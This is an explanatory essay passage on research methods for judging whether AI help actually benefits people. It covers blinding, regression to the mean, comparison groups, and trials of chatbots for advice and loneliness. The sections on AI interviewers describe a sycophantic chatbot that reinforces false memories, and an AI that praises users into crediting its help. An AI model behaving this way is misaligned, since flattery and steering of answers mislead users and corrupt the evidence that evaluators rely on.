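Many drug trials use *blinding*, so patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a *placebo*, an inactive copy. Patients who know they got the treatment may report feeling better because they expect to, which usually exaggerates the benefit. Those who know they got nothing may be disappointed, seek other treatment or drop out. Other treatment in this group tends to hide the benefit.

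*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) covers 12 trials, with 3,869 patients in total, that randomly assigned some people to a blinded comparison and others to an unblinded one. Ten of the trials tested acupuncture. Patients in those ten believed that the trial compared two kinds of acupuncture with no treatment, but one kind was a sham, such as shallow needling in the wrong places. They could not tell real from sham acupuncture, but they knew if they had received neither.

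On average, the unblinded comparisons exaggerated the benefit that patients reported by 0.56 standard deviations. That would make a treatment effect of 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium, look more than twice as large. The exaggeration was 0.63 in the acupuncture trials and 0.17 in the other two, where it could have been due to chance. One trial had blinded observers time how quickly people with arthritis could stand up and walk, and those measurements showed no sign of exaggeration. Patients who knew they were in an untreated group were also more likely to drop out (7%, compared with 4% in the blinded control groups).

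In most of these trials, this 0.56 is the difference between sham treatment and no treatment, and not all of it is misreporting. If the attention and the ritual of the needles relieved some pain, those patients did feel better, though not because of where the needles were placed.

Other researchers have compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials of similar treatments. An overview that Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite found that trials without full blinding exaggerated effects by 13% on average, and by 22% when the outcome was subjective. The later MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), did not confirm this. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The researchers divided the odds ratio in unblinded trials by the odds ratio in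 blinded ones, so a figure below 1 meant exaggeration. For outcomes that patients reported themselves, the figure was 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 1.34.

That range allows for a fair amount of exaggeration, none at all, or understatement. It comes from only 132 trials, and just 33 of them blinded patients. Blinded and unblinded trials may also differ in other ways, which is less of a problem in the studies that randomised patients to be blinded or not. Moustgaard and colleagues advise researchers to keep blinding patients until someone has repeated the work.

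The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A standard conversion turns the average exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations into a ratio of about 0.36, far outside MetaBLIND's range. The same conversion turns the 0.17 from the two trials without acupuncture into about 0.73, which is within that range. Knowing the treatment probably has a large effect when patients expect a lot and spend time with an enthusiastic practitioner, and a smaller effect in most of medicine.

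Someone who has spent weeks talking to a chatbot may be more like the acupuncture patient, but no study appears to have randomly assigned users of AI help to blinded and unblinded comparisons. Users generally know whether they had a chatbot. Researchers can hide which of two versions a person is using, but this only shows whether one version is better than the other. They can also use outcomes that don't depend on anyone's expectations, such as the tenant's bank statement. Or they can have an assessor who doesn't know who got which help judge the results, although an assessor can't directly observe another person's pain or loneliness.

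### Whether adaptation is an error

Response shift differs from the other problems because some researchers do not think it is always an error. Vanier, Oort and colleagues were still revising its definition in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021), two decades after Sprangers and Schwartz's account.

Those who treat a shift in people's rating standards as an error point out that a before-and-after comparison needs the same scale both times. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* describes people who were surprised by how well they could feel. One said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". The top of the scale this person first used was too low, so subtracting the first rating from the second gives a meaningless number. Adaptation can also hide a need for help. If people who can no longer walk report being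 as content as before, a treatment that restores walking will seem to help very little.

However, a person who has adapted to an illness may really have a better life than before. Suppose a man who can no longer play football comes to love chess and rates his life as highly as he used to. A researcher who lowers the man's score because his priorities have changed is claiming to know better than the man does how good his life is. Some kinds of help, including therapy for chronic pain, aim for this sort of change. Sprangers and Schwartz saw response shift as part of how people cope with illness.

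Peter Ubel and colleagues argued in 2010 that researchers should give up the term "response shift" because it covers both changes in how people use a scale and real changes in their quality of life. Separating the two settles much of the dispute. If a patient now rates a milder ache as a 5, the change is an error in the measurement of pain. If the chess player is happier, his quality of life has improved, but that isn't evidence about the condition of his legs. Researchers can ask people separately what they can do and how satisfied they are with their lives, and report both answers.

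The distinction doesn't settle every case. The woman with arthritis who asked only for ways to pass the time could give the same satisfaction score whether she had adapted or given up.

### When an AI asks the questions

Developers can now have the same AI give the help and ask how it went. Anthropic notes that the 1,250 professionals in its study knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed their answers. In these interviews, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them at work, and 35% said it mostly did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a more even split, with 47% collaboration and 49% doing tasks. People may have described their use flatteringly, but Anthropic also suggests that the two samples differed, or that people revised Claude's work after the chat ended.

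In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects with an AI as with a person, but comfort does not make their answers accurate. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) acknowledges this about its own results, which came from participants' impressions and included no comparison with human interviewers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people judge an AI's help more kindly when that AI asks the questions than when someone else does.

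An AI interviewer might also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details, such as a car when the robbers had come on foot. When later tested on those five points, people who had answered no misleading questions gave false answers 10.8% of the time. The rate was 21.6% for people who had answered the questions on a written form, 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a fixed script and 36.4% with a chatbot that responded freely. The rate for this last group had hardly changed a week later.

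This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had told the free chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. A sycophantic AI might do something similar without being told to. If it asks a tenant how much its letter helped to settle the dispute, and praises her for saying "a lot", it has suggested that the letter helped and then rewarded her for agreeing. A fixed questionnaire from someone else avoids this, but lacks the follow-up questions that make an interview useful.

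### When an AI shapes the standard

An AI can also change the standard people use to judge its help. A student who has learned from a chatbot what a good essay looks like will probably approve of the essays it helps her write. The then-test would not solve this, because she would apply the chatbot's standard to her old essays too. One student in Anthropic's larger survey felt that Claude was drawing the line between itself and the student, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

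The effect could spread to other parts of life. In the three-week study by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who talked to a neutral one. They may have started to expect friends to be as agreeable as the AI, or their friendships may have suffered. The study could not separate these explanations, and no published study appears to have measured response shift caused by AI help.

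Researchers could ask people to rate the same few examples, such as three short descriptions of friendships, before and after the help. If the ratings fall, people's standards have probably risen. This takes extra time, and people may judge an imaginary friendship differently from their own. A teacher who does not know which essays involved the chatbot could mark them.

### When an AI writes the answers

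Some people now let an AI fill in questionnaires for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025 with 250 paid participants. The researchers looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, and suspected it in under 10% of responses from one recruitment site, Prolific, and over 80% from another, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers an AI had written, and their figures include people who only used one to tidy their English. Participants who earn $1.25 for giving their views on drones also have less reason to answer carefully than patients reporting on their own recovery.

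AI-written answers probably inflate reported outcomes, since Xu and Malkin cite research in which such answers were more positive than people's own. The answers were also less varied, which would make an average look more certain than it is. A patient-reported outcome measure is supposed to record the patient's own answers without anyone interpreting them, so an answer that an AI made up doesn't qualify. This objection doesn't apply when an AI only types what a disabled patient dictates.

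Attempts to keep survey participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it, but so few had used it before that the difference may be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text but not whether the ideas in it came from the participant. Recording keystrokes could also make people less willing to answer questions about their health. Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that can operate a web browser, which often identified themselves as AI and declined to fill in surveys meant for people.

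## Working out what the AI's help changed

Suppose a researcher avoids all of these errors and gets honest, accurate scores from before and after people used an AI. The scores will show how much people changed, but not how much of the change came from the AI.

### Why people improve anyway

People tend to ask for help when things are at their worst. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a week without sleep will probably sleep better the next week anyway, and many colds, quarrels and low moods pass whatever anyone does. Help given at the low point therefore gets credit for improvement that might have happened without it.

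Part of this improvement is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with unusually high or low scores to score closer to the average next time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed over a century ago that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

Imagine that everyone in a town fills in a depression questionnaire twice, a month apart, and nobody gets any help in between. The average is 8 both times, the scores are equally spread out both times, and the correlation between the first and second scores is 0.6. For people who scored 15 the first time,

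expected later score = 8 + 0.6 × (15 − 8) = 12.2

Their scores fall by 2.8 points on average without any help. A score of 15 is high partly because the person is more depressed than most, which tends to last, and partly because of temporary causes such as a bad fortnight or a hasty answer. If the questionnaire had the PHQ-9's retest correlation of 0.84, measurement error would account for 1.1 points of the fall and real but temporary low mood for the other 1.7.

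A fall of 2.8 points is large enough to mislead, since Kounali and colleagues' threshold for feeling better was 1.7 points among people with moderate depression. If the town's scores have a standard deviation of 5, about one in five people who started at 15 will drop by 6 points or more, which the NHS would count as a reliable improvement.

The 2.8 figure depends on which group the people came from, so a researcher can't subtract it from every result. If the person who scored 15 belongs to a group of clinic patients whose average is 13, the same formula predicts a later score of 14.2.

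Regression to the mean can also make people who start out unusually well look worse later. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months*, a study of allergy treatment, symptom and medication scores fell by 37% on average in the most severely affected patients and rose by 156% in the least affected. The treatment would have looked effective in a clinic that saw only severe cases and harmful in one that saw only mild cases.

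Researchers still publish before-and-after studies of AI help. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, through their first four weeks. Three of the four authors work for Ash's maker, and they call the findings preliminary. People probably download such an app when they feel worse than usual, so some improvement would be likely even if the app did nothing.

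Without a comparison group, a study can greatly overstate how much an AI helped. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one month after people used a chatbot, their distress had fallen by 9.84 points, but it had also fallen by 7.26 points in the comparison group. The difference was 2.58 points, so attributing the whole 9.84-point drop to the chatbot would have made its effect look nearly four times as large.

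Without a comparison group, a researcher can also miss a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), one measure of students' well-being fell over a semester in the comparison group but stayed steady among students who had the AI. A researcher who looked only at the AI's users would have seen no change and concluded that the AI did nothing.

Researchers can reduce regression to the mean by measuring people several times before the help starts. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests this for pain patients, who may join a trial during a flare-up. But repeated measurements can't show who would have recovered anyway.

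### Letting chance decide who gets the help

Comparing users of an AI with non-users introduces another problem, because people choose whether to use it. Users may be lonelier than non-users, or more determined to solve their problems, and either difference could affect how they fare.

*Random assignment* removes that choice. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a group, so people who are lonely, determined or about to recover are equally likely to end up in either one. Both groups regress to the mean and recover naturally at about the same rate. If people in both groups start at 15, and a month later those with the AI average 10.2 and those without it average 12.2, the estimated benefit is 2 points. A before-and-after study of the people with the AI would have shown a benefit of 4.8.

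Chance can still leave the groups slightly different, especially in a small trial. Subtracting each person's starting score to correct for this can create an effect where none exists, as *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains. Suppose the AI does nothing, and by chance its group starts at 15 and the comparison group at 14.

| | With the AI | Without the AI | Apparent effect of the AI |
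| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | 15 | 14 | |
| Expected later score | 12.2 | 11.6 | 0.6 points worse |
| Fall in score | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 points better |

The correct adjustment subtracts only the part of the starting gap that is expected to persist, which is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, and leaves an effect of zero.

### Choosing the comparison

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but what the trial shows depends on what the comparison group gets.

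| The comparison group gets | Question | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Is the AI better than no help? | People know they got nothing, and some find help elsewhere |
| A place on a waiting list | Is it better to have the AI now than to wait for it? | People may put off tackling the problem, and the comparison ends when their turn comes |
| A web search | Does the AI add to what people can find for themselves? | Search engines may show AI-written answers too |
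| Another person | Can the AI replace a friend or a professional? | The result depends on how good that person is |
| A different AI conversation | Does this conversation do more than another one? | Both may help, or neither |

Without an AI, most people would still get some help. A tenant might search the web or ask a friend. The best way to find out what tenants gain from an AI is to compare those who use it with those who do whatever they normally would, except use an AI. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to compare those versions instead.

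Weak comparisons are common. In the 18 chatbot trials analyzed in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, the most frequent comparisons were waiting lists and books. A chatbot that beats a waiting list may be no better than a leaflet. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that chatbots reduced depression more than little or no help did, but not reliably more than another conversational program. A tougher comparison doesn't always shrink the effect, though. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found effects about as large in trials that gave the comparison group an active alternative as in trials that didn't.

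One trial can include several comparisons. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a small trial with Afghan women, some participants talked to GPT-4, some talked to a chatbot that acted as a supportive listener, and some joined a waiting list. Comparing GPT-4 with the waiting list tests whether an hour's conversation with it helps, and comparing it with the other chatbot tests whether it helps more than supportive listening alone. Researchers can also remove only the AI. *Bloom* (2025) compared an exercise app with the same app without its language model.

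### A sham operation on the knee

A trial of knee surgery shows how much we can learn from a convincing comparison. Around 2000, American surgeons performed over 650,000 keyhole operations a year for knee arthritis, at about $5,000 each. In studies without a comparison group, about half the patients reported less pain afterwards.

*A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) randomly assigned 180 patients in Houston to one of three procedures. In the first, the surgeon washed out the joint with at least 10 litres of fluid. In the second, he also smoothed the cartilage and removed loose debris. In the third, a sham, he sedated the patient, made three small cuts, asked for the instruments, moved the knee about and splashed water to imitate the sound of the operation, but put no instrument into the joint. He opened the envelope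 with each patient's assignment only once the patient was in the operating suite.

The sham operation was convincing. Two weeks later, 13.8% of the patients who had received it guessed that their operation was a sham, as did 13.2% of the other patients. The table gives average arthritis pain scores from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

| Procedure | Before | 2 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
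| Sham | 59.5 | 47.9 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Washing out | 59.3 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Washing out and smoothing | 59.3 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 54.0 |

All three groups had less pain than before, and patients who had the sham did about as well as those who had a real operation. A surgeon who saw only patients from the last row could reasonably have thought the operation worked, because their pain had eased. On the trial's main measure, pain in the treated knee after two years, neither real operation did better than the sham. On a timed test of walking and climbing stairs, patients who had the more extensive operation were slower than the sham group after two weeks and after one year.

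Comparing the surgery with the sham isolates the effect of what the surgeon did inside the joint. Because every patient had a procedure, the trial can't show whether the sham itself relieved pain. Patients had to be in at least moderate pain to enter, so regression to the mean would explain some of the improvement, and Moseley and colleagues say they can't separate the natural course of the illness from a placebo effect. The results also may not apply to everyone, because one surgeon did all the operations, nearly all the patients were men, and 44% of eligible patients declined to take part.

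Researchers can create a convincing sham for some kinds of AI help. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students worked on essays with one of two chatbots that used the same language model and the same screen. One analysed the student's argument and chose critical questions about it, while the other gave general educational support. The researchers didn't tell students about the comparison. This design can show whether the questioning method adds anything, but not whether students do better with a chatbot than without one.

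### Personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of everyday advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Each chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered a second set of questions.

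The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about equal size. In eight groups, people discussed a personal problem in the area they had chosen. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the AI's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether the AI received personal information about the user. The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest instead.

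In the eight advice groups, about three-quarters of the participants said they had followed the AI's advice, and those who followed it felt better than those who didn't. Without the hobby group for comparison, these results would have looked like a success.

| | Personal problems | Hobbies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they followed the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice for making them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
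| Followers' extra gain in well-being after 2–3 weeks | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The well-being figures come from a single score that combines about ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep, and are roughly in standard deviations. Following advice was associated with feeling better even when the advice was about a hobby. Acting on suggestions may do people good whatever the subject, or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial can't separate these explanations because people were randomly assigned to conversations, but chose for themselves whether to follow the advice.

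Comparing the groups as a whole is safer. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any average advantage of discussing a problem rather than a hobby was very small.

Talking to the AI may still have helped. People in the hobby group also got advice from GPT-4o, and most of them said they took it, so both conversations might have helped equally, or neither might have helped at all. Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, but that is a before-and-after comparison, and nobody knows how people would have fared over the same weeks without any conversation. The trial therefore can't support the claim in the paper's full title that AI advice "does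 not improve their well-being".

The figures for how many people followed the advice also rely on their own reports, which courtesy or poor memory may have distorted. Well-being is also a broad outcome, so someone could have used the advice to get a better job contract without their score changing much.

Unlike ordinary users, the participants were members of an online research panel whom the researchers paid to discuss a problem, and many may not have been at a low point when they did so. The trial tested a single conversation, with an extra filter to block harmful advice, so it provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night for months.

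Comparisons among the eight advice groups answer a narrower question, whether personalising the advice made a difference. When the AI had personal information about the user, 77.7% of people said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. But people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group.

### People who don't use the help or leave the study

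Researchers can offer people an AI but can't make them use it, and people in the comparison group may use one anyway. Suppose researchers offer an AI to 1,000 tenants and not to another 1,000. In the first group, 60% use an AI and 61% recover their deposits. In the second, 10% use an AI and 58% recover their deposits. The offer raised the recovery rate by 3 percentage points, but only half of the tenants who received it used an AI because of it.

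effect of using the AI = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use = 3 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 6 points

The division keeps all the tenants in the groups that chance put them in. Comparing only the 60% who used the AI with the tenants who had no offer could overstate the AI's effect, because tenants who take up an offer may be more organised than those who ignore it, and more likely to get their money back for that reason.

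The division is valid only if the offer affects deposits solely through use of the AI. If the email with the offer also reminded tenants of a legal deadline, the result would include the effect of the reminder. The offer also must not have discouraged anyone from using an AI. The 6 points apply only to tenants who used an AI because of the offer, not to those who would have used one anyway or those who would not have used one even with the offer.

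In the UK trial, the first assumption fails and the calculation goes badly wrong. Discussing a problem instead of a hobby raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points and lowered well-being at follow-up by 0.02. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that following the AI's advice lowers well-being by about 0.12. That figure is meaningless because a conversation about a personal problem can affect someone's mood whether or not they act on it, and because the two groups were following different kinds of advice.

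Drop-out is harder to fix, because it can undo the balance that random assignment created. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study without random assignment, followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year, but only 439 of 1,182 people completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people and kept 108 who had stopped using chatbots but still answered. A trial should also keep people who stop using the AI.

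Luettgau and colleagues lost only about 5% of their participants between the two sessions, partly because they raised the pay from at least £12 an hour for the first to £18 for the second. Dropout rates were also similar across the nine groups, and so few people left that any difference in who left could have changed the averages only slightly.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial that finds no difference may simply have been too small. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% threshold for statistical significance. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. The true effect, *d*, has to be about 2.8 times that size (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

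d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Moseley and colleagues planned to detect an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, so about 60 patients per group was a sensible size. In the deposit example, the difference between 60% and 58% is only about 0.04 standard deviations, so a trial would need about 10,000 tenants in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

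Small effects can still be worth detecting when the help costs almost nothing and millions of people use it. AI companies are well placed to detect them, since they can randomly assign very large numbers of users to different versions of a chatbot. It is harder for them to find out what happened to those users afterwards.

Researchers need fewer people if they measure the outcome before the help starts and adjust for it. The number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between the starting and later scores. In the UK trial *r* was at least 0.89, which would cut 1,600 people per group to about 330 or fewer. This explains why the trial's result was so precise even though only about 250 people discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues did not formally calculate a sample size, and nine equal groups were not the best choice for their main comparison. With 250 people on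 one side and about 2,050 on the other, that comparison was about as precise as one between two groups of 450.

### Harm that an average hides

An AI could help most people a little and harm a few badly, and the average would still look good, so researchers also need to count the people who got worse. Luettgau and colleagues did this with short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got worse by a meaningful amount or crossed the threshold for possible illness.

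People got worse at a similar rate whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby, and moods vary enough for some people to get worse in any fortnight. Without the hobby group for comparison, those figures might have looked like evidence that the AI had harmed one person in 14. But the hobby group was small. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a difference of about 3 percentage points, so the trial could have missed harm to two or three people in every 100. It also couldn't detect harm that both kinds of conversation caused equally.

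Most trials are too small to detect very rare harms. If none of 2,190 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,190, or 1 in 730. At that rate, about 137,000 of an AI's 100 million users would suffer it. Reports from users and doctors can reveal such cases, though they seldom show whether the AI caused them.

Looking separately at groups such as the youngest or most depressed people can reveal harm that an overall average hides. But each group is smaller than the whole sample, and checking many groups makes chance findings more likely, so it is best to choose the groups before seeing the results.

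### Scoring AI by what its users become able to do

AI developers usually judge their models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a score for the model's answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes judging AI by how much it changes people's ability to achieve their goals. It collects cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which AI scored well but results in practice were poor. The paper gives the number of cases as 28 in the abstract, and as 25 and 24 elsewhere.

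They find three recurring failures. In *proxy displacement*, developers measure something convenient instead of what matters. One healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate their needs, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. In *temporal collapse*, developers mistake performance with the AI today for lasting ability. In *distributional concealment*, a good average hides bad results for some groups.

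The cases illustrate these failures well but can't show how common they are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose ones where something had gone wrong. Some involve older prediction software instead of generative AI. A few rest on plausible worries, such as the idea that AI summaries weaken students' memory by sparing them the effort of recall.

Their formula for an AI's usefulness, in simplified notation, is

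utility = capability after − capability before

Capability is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a person's decisions and how much they remember, for a particular person, goal, setting and time. The authors prefer to report the measurements separately because a single total can conceal harm. For measuring lasting change, "before" means the person's capability before they ever used the AI. For measuring immediate assistance, it means what they can do without the AI at the time of the later measurement.

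Neither version of the formula shows by itself what the AI caused. For example, a junior programmer might score 60 on a test before using an AI. Six months later, she scores 70 with it and 50 without it. Meanwhile, similar programmers who never had the AI have improved from 60 to 65 through ordinary practice.

| Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Her score with the AI now, against her score before | +10 |
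| Her score with the AI now, against her score without it now | +20 |
| Her score with the AI now, against programmers who never had it | +5 |
| Her score without the AI now, against her score before | −10 |
| Her score without the AI now, against programmers who never had it | −15 |

The second row looks best because the AI has weakened her own skills, which makes its help look more valuable. The first overstates the gain because she would have improved anyway, and the fourth understates the loss for the same reason. Only the comparisons with programmers who never had the AI estimate its effect, and only if those programmers are similar to her. Random assignment would ensure this on average.

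Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as a "counterfactual change", meaning a change relative to what would otherwise have happened. They separately recommend comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their proposal therefore allows for a proper comparison group, but the subtraction in their formula doesn't supply one. A developer could apply the formula to existing users, report a gain and never learn how similar people fared without the AI.

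People also don't always want to learn to do the task themselves. If an AI's letter gets a tenant her deposit back, she has benefited even if she couldn't write the next one herself. But a student who wants to learn to write hasn't benefited from an excellent essay if she still can't write one alone.

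## Trials of AI help with health and emotional problems

A lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot may feel better for an hour but be just as lonely a month later. Several recent trials of AI companionship have found a gap between how much people liked the help and how much they benefited from it. Trials of AI as a treatment have had better results, though many used weak comparisons.

### A month of personal conversations in France

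The largest trial of AI companionship is Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*. The three economists asked about half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. This group could use any tool, such as ChatGPT, and talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The rest carried on as usual, which for some included using AI.

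The trial's published plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, gives reasons to expect either a good or a bad result. Describing a worry and getting a thoughtful reply might ease the worry and make it easier to face other people. But talking about problems every day might turn into brooding, and a convenient chatbot might replace a call to a friend.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that after four weeks, people in the AI group were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they enjoyed the conversations and, on average, rated them as more pleasant than the comparison group rated theirs, so a developer who had asked only for ratings would have counted the month as a success.

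The harm may have been small. According to the plan's calculation, a trial that 8,000 people completed could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, though few of those people would notice a change that small in themselves. Such an effect could still matter if millions of people talk to chatbots in this way.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the AI caused. The comparison group did not spend time on their problems every day by other means, so the harm could have come from the chatbot's replies or from a month of dwelling on personal troubles. A third group who wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped separate these explanations. Talking about feelings every day may also have made people quicker to notice and report loneliness, although that would not explain why they ate dinner alone more often.

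The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants' own counts of the days they talked to an AI. Some participants presumably ignored the instruction to do so every day, so the effect on those who followed it was probably larger than the group average.

### A chatbot, a fellow student and a diary

A smaller trial did include a diary. In Ruo-Ning Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university did one of three tasks every day for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student the researchers picked at random, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

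Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Li and her colleagues designed Sam to behave like an ideal friend who listens, remembers what the student said days earlier and celebrates good news. The table's figures come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* and Li's interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*.

| | Fellow student | Chatbot | Diary |
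| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in loneliness after two weeks | About 9% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Carried on after the trial ended | 33% | 14% | 3% |

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the diary, but this relief did not make them less lonely by the end of the trial. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which treats the symptom for a while.

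The researchers had an AI model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated the chatbot, Sam, as far more empathetic and engaged than the human partners. So the chatbot didn't fail for lack of sympathy. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that giving support matters as much as receiving it, and that a fellow student can offer things a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a game night. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details.

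The human partners met briefly in the laboratory before they began, which gave them an advantage unrelated to texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Most of the students were not very lonely to start with, which left little room for improvement. With about 100 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, before any adjustment for starting scores. It therefore gives fairly good evidence that a fellow student helped, but it can't rule out that the chatbot was slightly better than the diary.

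### Why other studies found relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) had more hopeful results. In one experiment, people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot that was useless, helpful but unemotional, or helpful and warm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, the unemotional one reduced it a little, and the warm one reduced it about as much as talking to another person. In a further study, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week and again felt less lonely.

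Guingrich and Graziano (2025) reported a longer trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They compared three weeks of using a companion chatbot with three weeks of playing word games, and found no significant effect on loneliness.

| Study | Alternative to the chatbot | When people reported loneliness | Result with the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A person, a worse chatbot or another short activity | Around each 15-minute chat, for up to a week | Less lonely |
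| Li | A fellow student or a diary | After two weeks | About the same as with the diary |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | After three weeks | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Ordinary life | After four weeks | Lonelier |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from when the researchers questioned participants. Someone who has just finished a friendly conversation reports how they feel at that moment, and Li accepts that people feel less lonely right after talking to an AI. Her trial's questionnaire asked about feeling left out or lacking companionship, which a single good conversation is unlikely to change.

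The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In a short experiment, people who don't get the warm chatbot spend a quarter of an hour on some other task, and most such tasks offer little companionship. In the French trial, the alternative was whatever people would otherwise have done, including seeing friends. A chatbot could easily be better for someone than watching a video but worse than spending time with friends or family.

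The same chatbot could also help people at first and harm them later. A conversation comforts people at once, but if it makes them slightly less likely to ring a friend, the harm takes weeks to build up. None of the studies in the table lasted long enough to show whether people's social lives later recovered or the harm kept growing.

Unequal drop-out makes some of the hopeful evidence less certain. In one study by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of one group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other.

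Chatbots may help very lonely people more than others. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a trial in which 120 severely lonely college students were less lonely after using the companion app Replika. The trial's plan also included psychological assessments and help with academic work, so companionship may not have been what helped.

### Heavier use and greater loneliness

In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a type of subject (personal, non-personal or open) and a form of chat (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). They analysed results for 981 people. An early version of their paper reported some small differences between the groups, including slightly more loneliness after personal conversations. In the revised version, none of the assigned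 conditions had a significant effect.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the trial. But heavy use may be a response to loneliness rather than a cause, since someone whose friends have moved away has more time to use a chatbot. The trial also had no comparison group without the chatbot.

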